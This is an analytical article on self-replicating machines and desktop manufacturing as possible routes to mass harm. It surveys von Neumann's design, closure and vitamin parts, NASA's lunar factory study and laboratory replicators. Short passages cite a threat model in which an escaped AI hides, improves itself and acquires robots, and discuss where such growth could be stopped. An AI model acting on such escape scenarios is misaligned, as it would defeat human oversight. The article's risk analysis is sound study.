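# Self-replicating machines and desktop manufacturing as means of mass harm

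## Self-replication, desktop manufacturing and the conditions for mass harm

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a set of machines working together, that builds working copies of itself. Desktop manufacturing means making finished parts at home or in a small workshop with 3D printers and other computer-controlled tools. Self-replicating machines were first studied as a mathematical problem in the 1940s and still exist mostly as designs, while hobbyists, schools and small firms use desktop tools every day. Writers on catastrophic risk are interested in both because either might let an AI system or a malicious person with very little equipment gain enough physical power to cause mass harm. Mass harm here means killing thousands of people or more, or disabling a country's essential systems.

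An army or an industry ordinarily grows only as fast as people can pay for it and build it. Self-replicating machines would build more of themselves, and their growth would speed up as their number rose. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, written around 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger expect that an AI that escaped its developers would hide, improve itself and acquire robots and other resources. Self-replicating machines would make it much easier to acquire those robots and resources. In the most extreme scenario, called gray goo, nanoscale replicators consume the living world to make copies of themselves.

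Desktop manufacturing makes dangerous goods harder to regulate. Governments control such goods largely where a few firms make, sell or ship them, by licensing factories, requiring serial numbers on guns and inspecting cargo. Someone with a 3D printer at home needs no factory and can get the design as a computer file. Turchin and Denkenberger think that cheap drone manufacture, combined with precise AI targeting, could turn clouds of drones into weapons of mass destruction, although they consider such drones more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe alone. RepRap, a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts, combines desktop manufacturing with partial self-replication.

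### Von Neumann's kinematic machine

Many people once thought that a machine could not copy itself even in principle. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, collects the usual objections. One is that machines can make only things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line makes cars but cars cannot make an assembly line. Another is that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy, and since the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

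The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a machine in a reservoir where large numbers of elementary parts float. About a dozen kinds of part would be enough. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a version with eight kinds. Four handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a device that welds two parts together and a device that cuts them apart. The machine catches parts that drift into it and tests each one to identify it. For example, a girder passes no signal, and a muscle shortens when stimulated. If the machine does not need a part, it throws it back and tries another. Its memory is a long chain of girders in which a protruding girder stands for 1 and a missing one for 0. The model became known as the kinematic machine because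 it deals with moving, positioning and joining parts.

The machine has three units. The constructor, which von Neumann called A, can build any machine made of the listed parts if it has a description of that machine. The copier, B, duplicates any description, much as an office device might read one punched tape and punch another just like it. The controller, C, switches the other two on in the right order. Copying then goes as follows:

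1. The constructor holds a description of A, B and C together.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which obeys the description as a series of orders. It gathers and joins parts until a second set of A, B and C is complete, with an empty place for a description.
3. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description without acting on it.
4. The controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine and sets the new machine loose.

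The description covers A, B and C but not itself, so there is no infinite regress. The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions to carry out and then as data to copy, and a longer description does not require a more complex copier. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene. Some people thought that machines can only make simpler machines, and he believed this was true below a certain level of complexity but false above it.

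The constructor in this scheme is a universal constructor. Given enough parts, it can build anything that can be made from those kinds of parts. A designer can therefore add the plan of another object, F, to the description, and the machine will produce F each time it copies itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, calls such a machine a "maker-replicator". Most of the potential for harm lies in F. A population of machines that only multiplied would take up material and space, but that would be a disaster in itself only in scenarios like gray goo.

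The argument shows that a self-copying machine is logically possible. Von Neumann later worked the idea out rigorously for an abstract checkerboard of identical cells, each of which can be in any of 29 states, and Freitas and Gilbreath credit him with a formal demonstration for that model. But the checkerboard is purely mathematical, and even the kinematic machine leaves out most of the physics. Its parts are supplied ready-made, so it needs no mine, smelter or machine shop. Von Neumann put off the question of energy, perhaps intending to add a battery to the list of parts later. He died in 1957, and according to Freitas and Merkle, nobody ever completed the design or built the machine, which might have needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of parts.

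The model also leaves out precision and wear. Every girder in it is perfect by definition. In a real workshop, a slightly worn tool cuts a slightly inaccurate part, and if that part goes into the next machine's tools, errors can build up over generations unless something measures and corrects them.

The choice of parts can also make self-replication trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a robot that only has to push a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. It does "reproduce", but somebody else has done nearly all the work. There is also little economic gain, since robots that are 99.99 percent complete are likely to be an expensive raw material, as Freitas and Merkle point out. Anyone who claims that a machine copies itself therefore needs to say what the machine started with.

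### Closure, vitamin parts and seeds

Engineers use the term closure for the share of its own materials, parts, energy and instructions that a replicating system supplies for itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) report on the same NASA study, which designed a lunar factory meant to copy itself. They ask whether a system can handle matter in every way its own construction requires, generate enough energy in the right form, and direct the whole process. Their test for parts is to take the factory apart and check whether it could have made every piece. The factory must also make enough of each piece, fast enough. If it needs 1,000 bearings to copy itself and makes 100 a year, the copy will take ten years, however good its other machines are.

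Closing the gaps is hard because each repair tends to open new ones. If the factory cannot make bearings, the designers add a bearing machine, whose own parts the factory may not be able to make. According to Freitas and Zachary, this process ends only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part that was not yet on the list. If that average is r, a list of n parts grows to n + nr + nr² + …, which comes to n/(1 − r) when r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and closure is impossible. A design of 1,000 parts would grow to 2,000 with r at 0.5, and to 10,000 with r at 0.9. The practical way to lower r is to build everything from a few simple, standard parts.

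The alternative is to supply the parts that a replicating system cannot make, such as computer chips. These are called vitamin parts, after vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make for themselves but people have to eat. Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90 to 96 percent closure was achievable, with the other 4 to 10 percent coming from Earth. Those studies dealt with factories that did not copy themselves, so the figures are only a rough guide for factories that would. Chips head most lists of vitamin parts. Freitas and Merkle, citing the engineer George Friedman, explain that producing a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment, a ratio of roughly 35,000 to 1, so it makes far more sense to ship the chips than the equipment.

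High percentages can be misleading, because a robot that has made 99 percent of its copy by weight still has no working copy if it lacks a chip. The supply of vitamin parts also limits the population. If each copy needs one imported chip, 10,000 chips allow at most 10,000 copies.

Complete closure of materials and parts is certainly possible at a large enough scale, because industrial countries already have something close to it. The factories of the United States, taken together, can make more factories. Freitas and Merkle also cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned iron ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations into finished cars. This is a weaker example, because the complex didn't produce copies of itself. Both examples also relied on large numbers of workers. Freitas and Merkle count a system as self-replicating even when people direct it,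 which is reasonable as engineering. But human involvement matters a good deal when assessing the potential for harm, because workers can refuse to take part or call the police.

Nobody knows how small such a system could be. A seed is the smallest starting set of equipment from which a replicating system can grow, and the danger would differ greatly between a seed that fits in a garage and one the size of Ohio. The NASA team proposed 100 tons for the Moon, but Freitas and Zachary called their numbers crude estimates and wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" remained unknown.

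### The arithmetic of doubling

If every machine in a population keeps building copies at the same rate, the number of machines after time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number at the start and T is the doubling time, the time the population takes to double. An economy's output can have a doubling time in the same way. The table compares one machine that doubles every year with an ordinary factory that makes 100 machines a year and never expands.

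| Years | Population from one self-copying machine | Total output of the fixed factory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 500 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,000 |

The ordinary factory is ahead of the replicating machines for nine years, but soon afterwards they far surpass it. Anyone watching only the early years would see little cause for alarm, which explains much of the fear that replicating machines inspire.

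The result depends heavily on the doubling time, T. If T is two years, the single machine has become 1,024 machines after 20 years and is still behind the factory. If T is six months, the population passes a million in ten years. The starting number matters much less, because beginning with 100 machines instead of one saves fewer than seven doublings. Destroying 99 percent of the machines likewise sets the population back by fewer than seven doublings, which makes it hard to stop late.

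No real population follows the formula for long. The formula does not account for machines wearing out. If the average machine breaks down before it has finished one copy, the population shrinks, however short its calculated doubling time. Materials and energy also run out or have to come from further away. Space can be a limit too. Freitas and Zachary cite a geometrical argument that units packed side by side on flat ground can double only for as many generations as each unit has sides. After that, the units in the middle would have no room to build, and growth would slow from exponential to quadratic. They add that a factory could avoid this by moving materials in and out through its interior. The formula therefore describes growth without these limits, and much of the dispute over replicating machines is about how soon the limits would take effect.

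### Copying software is a different matter

Computer programs already copy themselves quickly. Freitas and Merkle treat the thousands of kinds of self-copying computer virus as proof that an artificial replicator can have complete closure of information. These viruses are not evidence that a replicator can have closure of matter or energy. When the ransomware WannaCry spread around the world in 2017, each copy needed a computer that somebody had already built, connected and plugged in, so the number of such computers limited its spread.

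An AI that copies itself onto other computers is in the same position. It may gain a great deal, including control of existing equipment. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the danger of malicious software depends on how many hardware systems it can reach and how powerful they are, so a virus in a few nuclear command systems could matter more than one in a million home computers. However, the AI would need factories to have more robots than the world already contains.

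Desktop manufacturing combines the copying of files with the copying of objects. A design file can reach a million people in a day at almost no cost. But each copy of the object takes hours of printing, plastic, electricity and a working printer, and often some metal parts and patience from the owner.

### Four questions

Whether a given machine could take someone from a small start to mass-scale harm depends on the answers to four questions.

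- What must come from outside? The answer includes ores, power, vitamin parts, instructions and human labour.
- How fast does it multiply, and for how long can it keep that up? A tool that does not copy itself has a rate of output instead of a doubling time, and belongs with the fixed factory in the table.
- What harm does the product do? A million copies of a harmless machine remain harmless, while a small number of the right weapon might be enough.
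- Where can it be stopped? A government might act against the supplier of a part, the source of power, the seller of the machine, the design file or the person using it.

A workshop that buys its chips, motors and raw materials can be small and easy to hide, but it leaves a trail of purchases and cannot keep running without deliveries. A system that made everything for itself would have no suppliers to cut off, but it would need mines, furnaces and power stations. With any technology now in use, these are large, hot and visible from the air.

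## NASA's 1980 design for a factory that copies itself

In the summer of 1980, during a ten-week NASA study of automation, a team of four tried to design a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. Its mine, chemical works, foundry, assembly plant and power station had to fit into 100 tons of machinery that could land there. According to Freitas and Merkle, the study's leaders had decided to avoid self-copying machines as too controversial, but Robert Frosch, who then ran NASA, came in the third week and insisted that somebody look at them. Freitas was one of the four designers and edited the final report, which is the main account of the design.

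Frosch's interest was largely economic. A NASA working group had calculated in 1979 that 100 tons of ordinary machinery on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. If the machinery made more machinery first, the job would take less than 20 years. The 1980 team had to work out what those 100 tons would consist of.

### The 100-ton seed

After landing, the seed would spend a year unpacking itself into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots resembling front loaders would level the ground, then five paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight and let it harden into a floor of basalt slabs. A roof of solar cells would cover the disc at a height of three or four metres. Radio beacons would locate each robot to within a centimetre, since the team wanted to avoid relying on machine vision. The factory would grow outwards by adding machinery at its rim, and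 it could also build a complete new seed and send it elsewhere.

Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for the seed:

| Subsystem | Mass in tons |
|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Fabrication of parts | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
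| Total | 63 to 146 |

The team chose 100 tons before working out the details. It was about what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, and earlier proposals had used the same figure. A much smaller seed looked difficult because some of the equipment does not shrink in proportion. The acid plant that extracts metals, for example, has a practical minimum of about one ton. The low end of the range is also too low, because its 0.1 tons for fabrication cannot include the machinery for making electronics, which is listed at 7 tons in an appendix.

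The power estimates vary even more, from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with 1.7 megawatts as the working figure. A second factory design in the same study needed gigawatts.

### From soil to a finished machine

The mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and deliver about 4,000 tons of soil a year, 40 times the mass of the machinery to be built. Magnets would pull out the small amount of metallic iron. An electric field would separate the remaining minerals in a liquid, and hydrofluoric acid would break them down so the plant could recover silicon, aluminium, magnesium, titanium and more iron. Heating the soil would release trapped gases containing hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen. The waste would go back into the pit, and the paving robots could later build over it.

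In the fabrication sector, a casting robot would choose from about 1,000 patterns, one for each kind of part, or carve a new shape. It would press the shape into plaster, and molten aluminium would fill the mould. A laser would trim the parts that needed more accuracy. The factory would make thin sheet by depositing aluminium vapour on plaster, and the laser could slice the sheet into wire. Threads of melted basalt would insulate the wire. Finished parts would go to a warehouse, and assembly robots would fit them together and inspect the result. Mobile robots would then carry the assembled unit to the rim and install it.

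The schedule left almost no time for breakdowns. If the average part weighs 100 grams, a 100-ton factory has about a million parts, and the casting robot would have to make one about every 30 seconds, all year round.

The team also chose a replication time of one working year as a target and then checked whether the equipment could meet it. The study's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because most of the Moon is dark half the time, so the doubling time is two calendar years.

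Freitas and Gilbreath also write that after 18 years the factories could produce over 4 billion tons a year, roughly the industrial output of the whole world at the time. This assumes that all the factories work together on each new copy, so that every new machine starts helping at once. In that ideal case the population grows about 2.7 times per working year instead of doubling. Even then, their table lists 3.7 billion tons, and only after 36 calendar years. With ordinary doubling it lists 13 million tons, about 280 times less.

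### What the factory could make for itself

For raw materials, the team measured closure by asking how much soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of itself. For a single element n, the answer is

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the finished machine, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the plant manages to extract, which the team set at 0.93. The same soil can yield every element in turn, so the hardest element to obtain sets the total.

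Suppose a machine is half iron and 1 percent copper. The soil of the Moon's dark plains is 13.2 percent iron, so each kilogram of machine needs about 4 kilograms of soil for its iron. The same soil has only 14 parts of copper per million, so the copper needs about 750 kilograms of soil, even though the machine contains one-fiftieth as much copper as iron.

For this reason the factory has aluminium wire and no copper. The team cut its list to 18 elements: iron, aluminium, magnesium, titanium, manganese, chromium, calcium, silicon, oxygen, carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, sodium, sulphur, phosphorus, fluorine, chlorine and boron. Freitas and Zachary calculate that with this list, 45 kilograms of soil would supply all the materials for each kilogram of machine. A factory that used the 84 elements in their estimate for American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, and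 processing that much would lengthen the replication time from one year to centuries.

Of the materials the factory needed, hydrogen was in the shortest supply. The soil processed in a year would yield about 200 kilograms, and the factory needed nearly all of it for water, ammonia and acids. The design allowed 5 percent for losses, so one bad leak could have stopped replication. The shortage now looks less serious because spacecraft have since found water ice near the Moon's poles.

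The case that the factory could make its own parts was weaker. A proper test would have required a list of every screw, shaft and spring, which the team estimated would take tens of thousands of hours to compile. Instead, the team argued that most machines consist of general types of part, such as bolts, wheels, rods, tubes and springs, and that four processes (casting, vapour deposition, drawing basalt into thread and laser cutting) could make most of these. The laser could even finish its own mirrors. This argument is reasonable for a wheel or a bracket, but it doesn't show that a million parts would fit together and work.

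The study concluded that full closure was possible in principle but probably not worth the trouble at first. Reaching more than 90 percent closure of materials took only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, and nearly all the remaining effort went into the last few percent. Freitas and Zachary therefore suggest it may be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95 percent and bring the rest from Earth as vitamin parts.

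### Electronics and the growth of imports

Electronics were the hardest part to make because of the equipment and precision required. The plaster moulds were accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre, while the features on a chip were already only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide in 1980. Chips also need silicon with about one part of impurity in a billion, and very clean rooms, which would be hard to maintain in a factory surrounded by dust. Material was not the obstacle, since the soil could supply four kilograms of boron a year, enough to treat at least a ton of silicon chips. The team left the electronics plant to a separate paper by Zachary.

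The factory also needed chips, since every robot used them. The team estimated that the control system needed about 2 gigabytes to run the factory and 34 gigabytes to describe it, which an ordinary phone can now hold. The team did not have the software, because the necessary machine intelligence was, it said, beyond the technology of 1980. It expected to wait two or three decades.

Even a small share of imported parts becomes a large tonnage as the factories multiply. A hypothetical 100-ton factory with 95 percent closure by mass needs 5 tons of imported parts for each copy. If the number of factories doubles every year, so do the yearly imports, from 5 tons in the first year to 2,560 tons in the tenth, when 512 factories become 1,024.

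Raising closure to 99 percent only delays the problem. Each copy then needs one ton of imports instead of five, but total imports return to their earlier level after less than two and a half more doublings in the number of factories. Imports stop growing only when closure is complete or the factories stop multiplying.

### Beginning with machines that cannot copy themselves

The team planned to begin with a robot assembling another robot from ready-made sections, and to use raw materials only at the end. NASA's new leadership, which arrived in 1981, did not fund the plan.

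Three decades later, a group at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed starting instead with a set of machines that cannot copy itself, then having each generation build a more capable one (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*). The first set to be landed would weigh 7.7 tons. It would have five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. People on Earth would operate the robots by remote control, with a delay of about two and a half seconds.

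The second generation of machines is worse than the first, which comes from Earth's best factories but can produce only crude alloys, so the machines it builds weigh about 2.5 times as much. Later generations improve, much as industry did after the 1700s but faster, because people on Earth already understand the technology. At the start, all the electronics come from Earth. The third generation is meant to make 90 percent of its own, the fourth 95 percent, the fifth 99 percent and the sixth all of them. To make this possible, the third generation has to build 80 tons of construction equipment, which the fourth uses to build dust-free laboratories for making chips.

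In the model, this takes as little as 12 tons landed over about 20 years and leaves 156 tons of industry with 60 humanoid robots. With faster manufacturing and 41 tons landed, the result is as much as 40,000 tons of industry and 100,000 robots. When Metzger and colleagues ran the model without local chip-making, the mass of imports grew exponentially, probably because electronics make up roughly 390 kilograms of the first 7.7 tons. That is about 5 percent, the same share as in the example above. They cite a launch price of about $10,000 per kilogram to low orbit and a need for four kilograms in orbit for every kilogram landed. At those rates, sending 5,000 tons of parts would cost some $200 billion.

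The model is a spreadsheet whose results depend heavily on a few assumptions. In it, each printer produces half a kilogram an hour, while commercial machines at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the slower speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two. If the machines have sunlight 40 percent of the time instead of 70, the industry ends up less than a tenth the size. The estimates also leave out the cost of developing the machines and paying the operators on Earth.

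Still, the strategy has an advantage over the 1980 design because fewer things must work on the first day. It also changes when outsiders could intervene. In the cheaper version, the industry stays near 100 tons until closure is complete, and only then grows quickly. For years it depends on chips and operators from Earth, so whoever supplies them can end the project, but later it needs neither. Metzger and colleagues see a national security risk because the first country to control such an industry could keep its lead over any that started later.

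More recent work has been on components. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, is trying to extend the RepRap printer so that it can make most of its own parts, including metal ones. The Space Settlement Progress article *Self-replicating "living" machines for lunar settlement* reports that electronics, motors and sensors would at first still come from Earth, and that a fully autonomous version would need considerable advances in AI and automation.

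Ellery's designs also differ from NASA's on power. The 1980 team rejected nuclear reactors as too heavy and too hard to copy. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, a paper about traces that alien machines might have left, Ellery (2025) argues that a replicating system could build simple reactors from lunar materials, modelled on Magnox, an early British type. Such a factory would not have to stop at night, but it would also have to make nuclear fuel. Ellery calls self-replication a near-term capability, which seems optimistic while the chips, motors and sensors still come from elsewhere.

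### What would change on Earth

Most of the materials problem disappears on Earth. Water supplies hydrogen, air supplies nitrogen, and anyone can buy copper wire and steel bars. Some things are harder, because machines rust and processes that could use the Moon's natural vacuum need pumps. Overall, though, a factory on Earth could order what it cannot make, so it could have much lower closure than one on the Moon and still multiply faster. The 5,000 tons of parts in the example would fit in 250 lorries.

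People can fill the other gaps. An appendix in Freitas and Gilbreath describes a visit to a company that made farm and paper-mill machinery. It had a foundry, a machine shop, a woodworking shop and a toolroom that kept everything running, and the visitor thought the complex could duplicate itself with human help. It would still have needed electricity, buildings and perhaps some castings from outside. If robots had replaced the workers, it would have needed computer chips from outside too. A self-copying factory on Earth could therefore start as an ordinary engineering firm and automate one job at a time.

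A single factory on the scale of the NASA seed might not attract much attention at first. It would dig about 11 tons of soil a day and use as much electricity as a small industrial plant. But 1,000 of them would dig 4 million tons a year and cover about 11 square kilometres, not counting the pits. They would draw 1.7 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. Neighbours, power companies and tax inspectors would all notice. By then the owner might be rich and influential, so noticing would help only if somebody had the authority and the will to act.

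The NASA factory was meant to make solar cells and spacecraft parts, but its designers wanted it to build "useful products of any conceivable design". It would need only different instructions to make weapons, and someone other than the owner could give them. Freitas and Gilbreath warn that a robot with a faulty program could act like a virus, entering other factories and using their machines to make copies of itself.

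Cutting off the supply of chips would probably remain the best way to stop self-replicating factories. In the NASA design, each factory makes its own chips, so there would be no single supplier to cut off. But Metzger and colleagues think it would be more efficient for specialised sites to supply one another, and suggest that one laboratory could make the chips for the whole lunar industry. Closing that laboratory would stop the production of new robots everywhere once the stock of chips ran out.

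## Robots that have copied themselves in laboratories

Several laboratories have built machines that carry out some version of the first step in NASA's 1980 plan, in which a robot assembles another robot from ready-made sections. None of these machines makes the sections itself.

### Assembly and fabrication

Fabricating parts from raw material is much harder than assembling finished ones. For example, two Truss Links, bar-shaped robot modules from Columbia University, join when their ends come close enough for the magnets to snap together. But to make a Truss Link from raw material, a machine would have to produce neodymium magnets, lithium batteries, electric motors and a microcontroller with Wi-Fi, which takes mines, chemical plants and a chip factory.

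A robot that only assembles ready-made modules can build a complete copy of itself and still have almost no closure, which is the share of its own parts that a machine can make, because every module is a vitamin part, meaning one that must be supplied from outside.

### Columbia's robots and their operators

The newest result comes from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a module with two triangular segments, two powered joints, a battery, a small computer and magnets at its ends. Three modules form a robot called the trilobite, and five form one called the seal.

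To copy the seal, a person watches it and uses a web browser to send one command at a time, telling it to step forward, turn left or turn right. The operator steers it to five loose modules in turn, and each one sticks to it magnetically. The new modules lie flat, then fold up into a second seal while still attached to the first. The operator then starts a programmed sequence in which the two bodies move against each other until the magnets between them separate. The parent keeps its original five modules, and the copy consists entirely of new ones.

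Zhang and colleagues report one successful copy of each robot and do not say how long the copying took. Each parent had just enough loose modules for one copy. The new seal could turn when commanded and has the same hardware as its parent, but nobody has tested whether it can copy itself.

The Truss Link comes from an earlier project in the same laboratory. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots meant to grow by taking parts from their surroundings or from other robots. Under the project's rules, they can receive physical help only from robots made of the same modules, and can be supplied only with energy and robot parts. A link is 28 centimetres long and can stretch to 43, and on its own it can only crawl forwards and backwards.

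In the main experiment, an operator at a keyboard controlled seven links on a sloping, carpeted track 3.9 metres long. Six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape with a tail. It crawled off a ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. Folding was the hardest step. Over 37 attempts, the team adjusted the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned the controls. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

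Besides this growth, the laboratory came close to getting a robot to copy itself. A finished robot stood on a slotted platform, lowered its walking stick through the slot like a crane and lifted the joint between a triangle and a star below. The loose ends shuffled together into a new tetrahedron, which crawled away after about ten minutes. It had six links and its helper had seven, so it was not quite a copy until it found a walking stick of its own. The team needed 61 trials to find a workable arrangement, then succeeded in three of ten attempts. Operator errors, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections caused many of the failures. Each new tetrahedron uses up six links, and the materials for each link cost more than $200.

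Wyder and colleagues also simulated six links moving at random, to see how much the results depended on the operator. The flat shape with a tail formed in 44.3 percent of 2,000 runs, helped by favourable starting positions, but the tetrahedron never formed. They still conclude that the links could "grow" by moving randomly if they had more time. That may be true, but the simulation supports it only for flat shapes.

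### Cornell's cubes

Lipson's previous laboratory, at Cornell University, had built robots that copied themselves without an operator almost 20 years earlier. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes these robots, which were built from cubes about 10 centimetres across. Each cube contains a motor, a microprocessor with the complete program for copying, and electromagnets that grip or release other cubes. Each is split along a diagonal into halves that can swivel, so a stack of cubes can bend over.

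Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes how a stack of four cubes copies itself. The stack bends down and leaves its top cube on the table, then the other three collect new cubes from feeding points and add them to the first. A robot cannot reach over another of its own height, so the new stack helps to complete itself by standing up. The copying took about two and a half minutes, according to the caption to the paper's pictures, reproduced in the blog post *Robotics* (2005). During that time, people only refilled the two feeding points. The robot drew power from contacts in the table and followed a fixed sequence of movements, so the next cube had to be waiting in the right place.

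The robot builds copies of itself from factory-made cubes, so it can keep multiplying only as fast as a factory makes them. If every robot copied itself in two and a half minutes, one would become nearly 17 million in an hour. Those robots would contain 67 million cubes and, at the 625 grams per cube given in *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), weigh about 42,000 tons.

The longest run of self-copying lasted only two generations. *Evolved and Designed Self-Reproducing Modular Robotics* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues, 2007) reports two physical robots that each got that far. The researchers also used an evolutionary program, which changes designs at random and keeps the best, to find new robot shapes and the movements each would need to copy itself.

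Gregory Chirikjian, who worked on self-replicating robots at Johns Hopkins University, objected in a *Science News* report by Weiss that the Cornell robot put complex parts together in a trivial way. He would have preferred a robot that turned simple parts into something more complex. Lipson argued that self-replication is a matter of degree, and his group proposed a measure that gives a lower score to a machine that needs a special environment, a lot of outside help or only a few parts. This is a sensible answer to the dispute over the term, but it means accepting most of Chirikjian's point, because the cubes have only a few parts and need both a special environment and a lot of outside help.

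### MIT's shared building blocks

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has tried to make the parts more uniform and to use self-copying robots for construction. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system in which the robots and the structures they build are made of the same small blocks, called voxels. A robot can add blocks to the structure, assemble another robot, or assemble a larger robot that carries more at once.

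The reasoning resembles NASA's. On a big structure, a few small robots spend much of their time travelling, so building more robots first can be worthwhile. The group worked out when to do this and how large the new robots should be, and in simulation the approach made large projects more efficient.

The group's earlier blocks, called voxels, were only structural, while the newer ones carry power and data from block to block, according to Popular Science's *These robots can build almost anything*. This lets a pile of blocks become a working robot, but it shifts more of the difficulty to making the blocks, which people still have to do. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the MIT centre behind the work, told MIT News that a fully autonomous system of this kind was still years away. In a 2026 workshop report, *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions*, he still listed self-reproducing robots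 among his current projects.

### Xenobots

Xenobots are swimming clumps of frog cells, up to about a millimetre across. They need no program, operator or battery, which makes them more self-sufficient than any of the robots above. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues took stem cells from day-old frog embryos and let them stick together in balls of about 3,000 cells. Within days the balls grew tiny beating hairs and began to swim.

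The researchers put 12 of these balls into a dish six centimetres wide with about 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam overnight, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. A pile of at least 50 cells could develop over five days into a new swimming ball. To check that the parents were responsible, the team also left loose cells in a dish without any balls, and no new balls formed.

Between generations, people moved the offspring to a clean dish, waited for them to mature, picked the largest and gave them fresh loose cells. Each round took about a week. In four of five trials the copying lasted one generation, and in the fifth it lasted two. The offspring became fewer and smaller with each generation until they were too small to swim.

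An evolutionary program then searched for a better parent shape and found a C, which scoops up loose cells in its opening. The researchers carved this shape by hand with forceps and a fine hot wire. In three trials, the C-shaped parents started lines that lasted two, three and four generations, though a fungal infection ended the shortest line early.

The C-shaped parents still produced ball-shaped offspring. These were larger than usual, which probably explains why the copying went on longer. In von Neumann's machine, the description would carry an improvement on to later copies, but xenobots have nothing that clearly plays that role. Each cell contains the full frog genome, but the genome does not specify the C shape.

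Xenobots don't make their own parts either. Their cells come from frog embryos, with enough stored energy to last 10 to 14 days. Kriegman and colleagues argue that such parts are easier to obtain than mined materials, since one female frog can produce thousands of eggs a day and frogs breed. But someone has to keep the frogs, collect the embryos and separate the cells, and the team combined material from 30 embryos to make each batch.

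In a simulation, xenobots pushed wires together as they multiplied, completing circuits that switched on lights. The number of lights grew with the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth. The model assumed a continuing supply of fresh cells and new circuits.

### A replicator made of simple blocks

*Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) describes a system whose parts are simpler than electronic modules. It has five basic types of block and no computer. Simple blocks are inert building material. Movers expand to push other blocks, gluers stick neighbouring blocks together, and sorters have ridges that fit the grooves on only some blocks. Dissolvable blocks fill gaps during construction and then disappear.

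The instructions are a tape of blocks whose bumps stand for binary numbers. Copying the system takes six kinds of machine, modelled on the processes inside living cells:

1. A stick-maker glues simple blocks into short sticks, and a copier presses these against the tape to make a duplicate.
2. A sorter separates loose blocks by type, and recyclers load each type onto its own kind of carrier.
3. A decoder tries carriers against the tape. When one fits, the decoder pushes its block off and moves the tape along, which produces a stream of blocks in the right order.
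4. A builder glues the stream into rows, the rows into sheets and the sheets into a solid object, such as another builder.

The advantage is that a new machine never requires a new kind of part, so the parts list cannot keep growing as it could for the NASA factory. Lano estimates that eight varieties of block would be enough for 19 machines of about 120 blocks each, or 2,280 blocks. That estimate is close to a minimum, because movers that push in different directions or at different times count as separate varieties, and Lano thinks it would take some ingenuity to use fewer than 16. By the same method, 16 varieties would need 35 machines and about 4,200 blocks.

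The tape is much larger than the machines. Lano gives its size as 72,960 blocks, although his assumption of eight blocks per instruction seems to imply only about 18,000.

The model is simple largely because it assumes an unlimited supply of blocks, each with the power to move, glue or sort built in. It also leaves out gravity, fluid resistance and rotation, and joined blocks never break apart. Lano simulated the individual machines, but he does not show how parts travel between them, how finished machines get into position or what starts and stops them. He admits that this control problem looks much harder than von Neumann suggested. Even in the model, a sorter recognises only about 4 percent of randomly turned blocks on each pass, and one jammed machine can stop all the others.

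Lano concludes that self-replication is within reach of current technology. The model doesn't establish that, because nobody has shown how to make blocks with these properties cheaply, or how to make very small ones at all. It does show that a replicator could work without chips, which would otherwise be the most obvious supply to cut off.

### Could they spread?

None of these machines could spread outside its prepared setting. The Cornell researchers observed that rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space, and their own robots could replicate only on a powered table that people kept supplied with parts. Xenobots need loose frog stem cells in clean salt water at a suitable temperature, which a pond does not provide. Columbia's seal is the most independent, since it carries its own batteries and its modules lay scattered in the open, but it would have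 to stop replicating when it used up the spare modules, even with floor space left.

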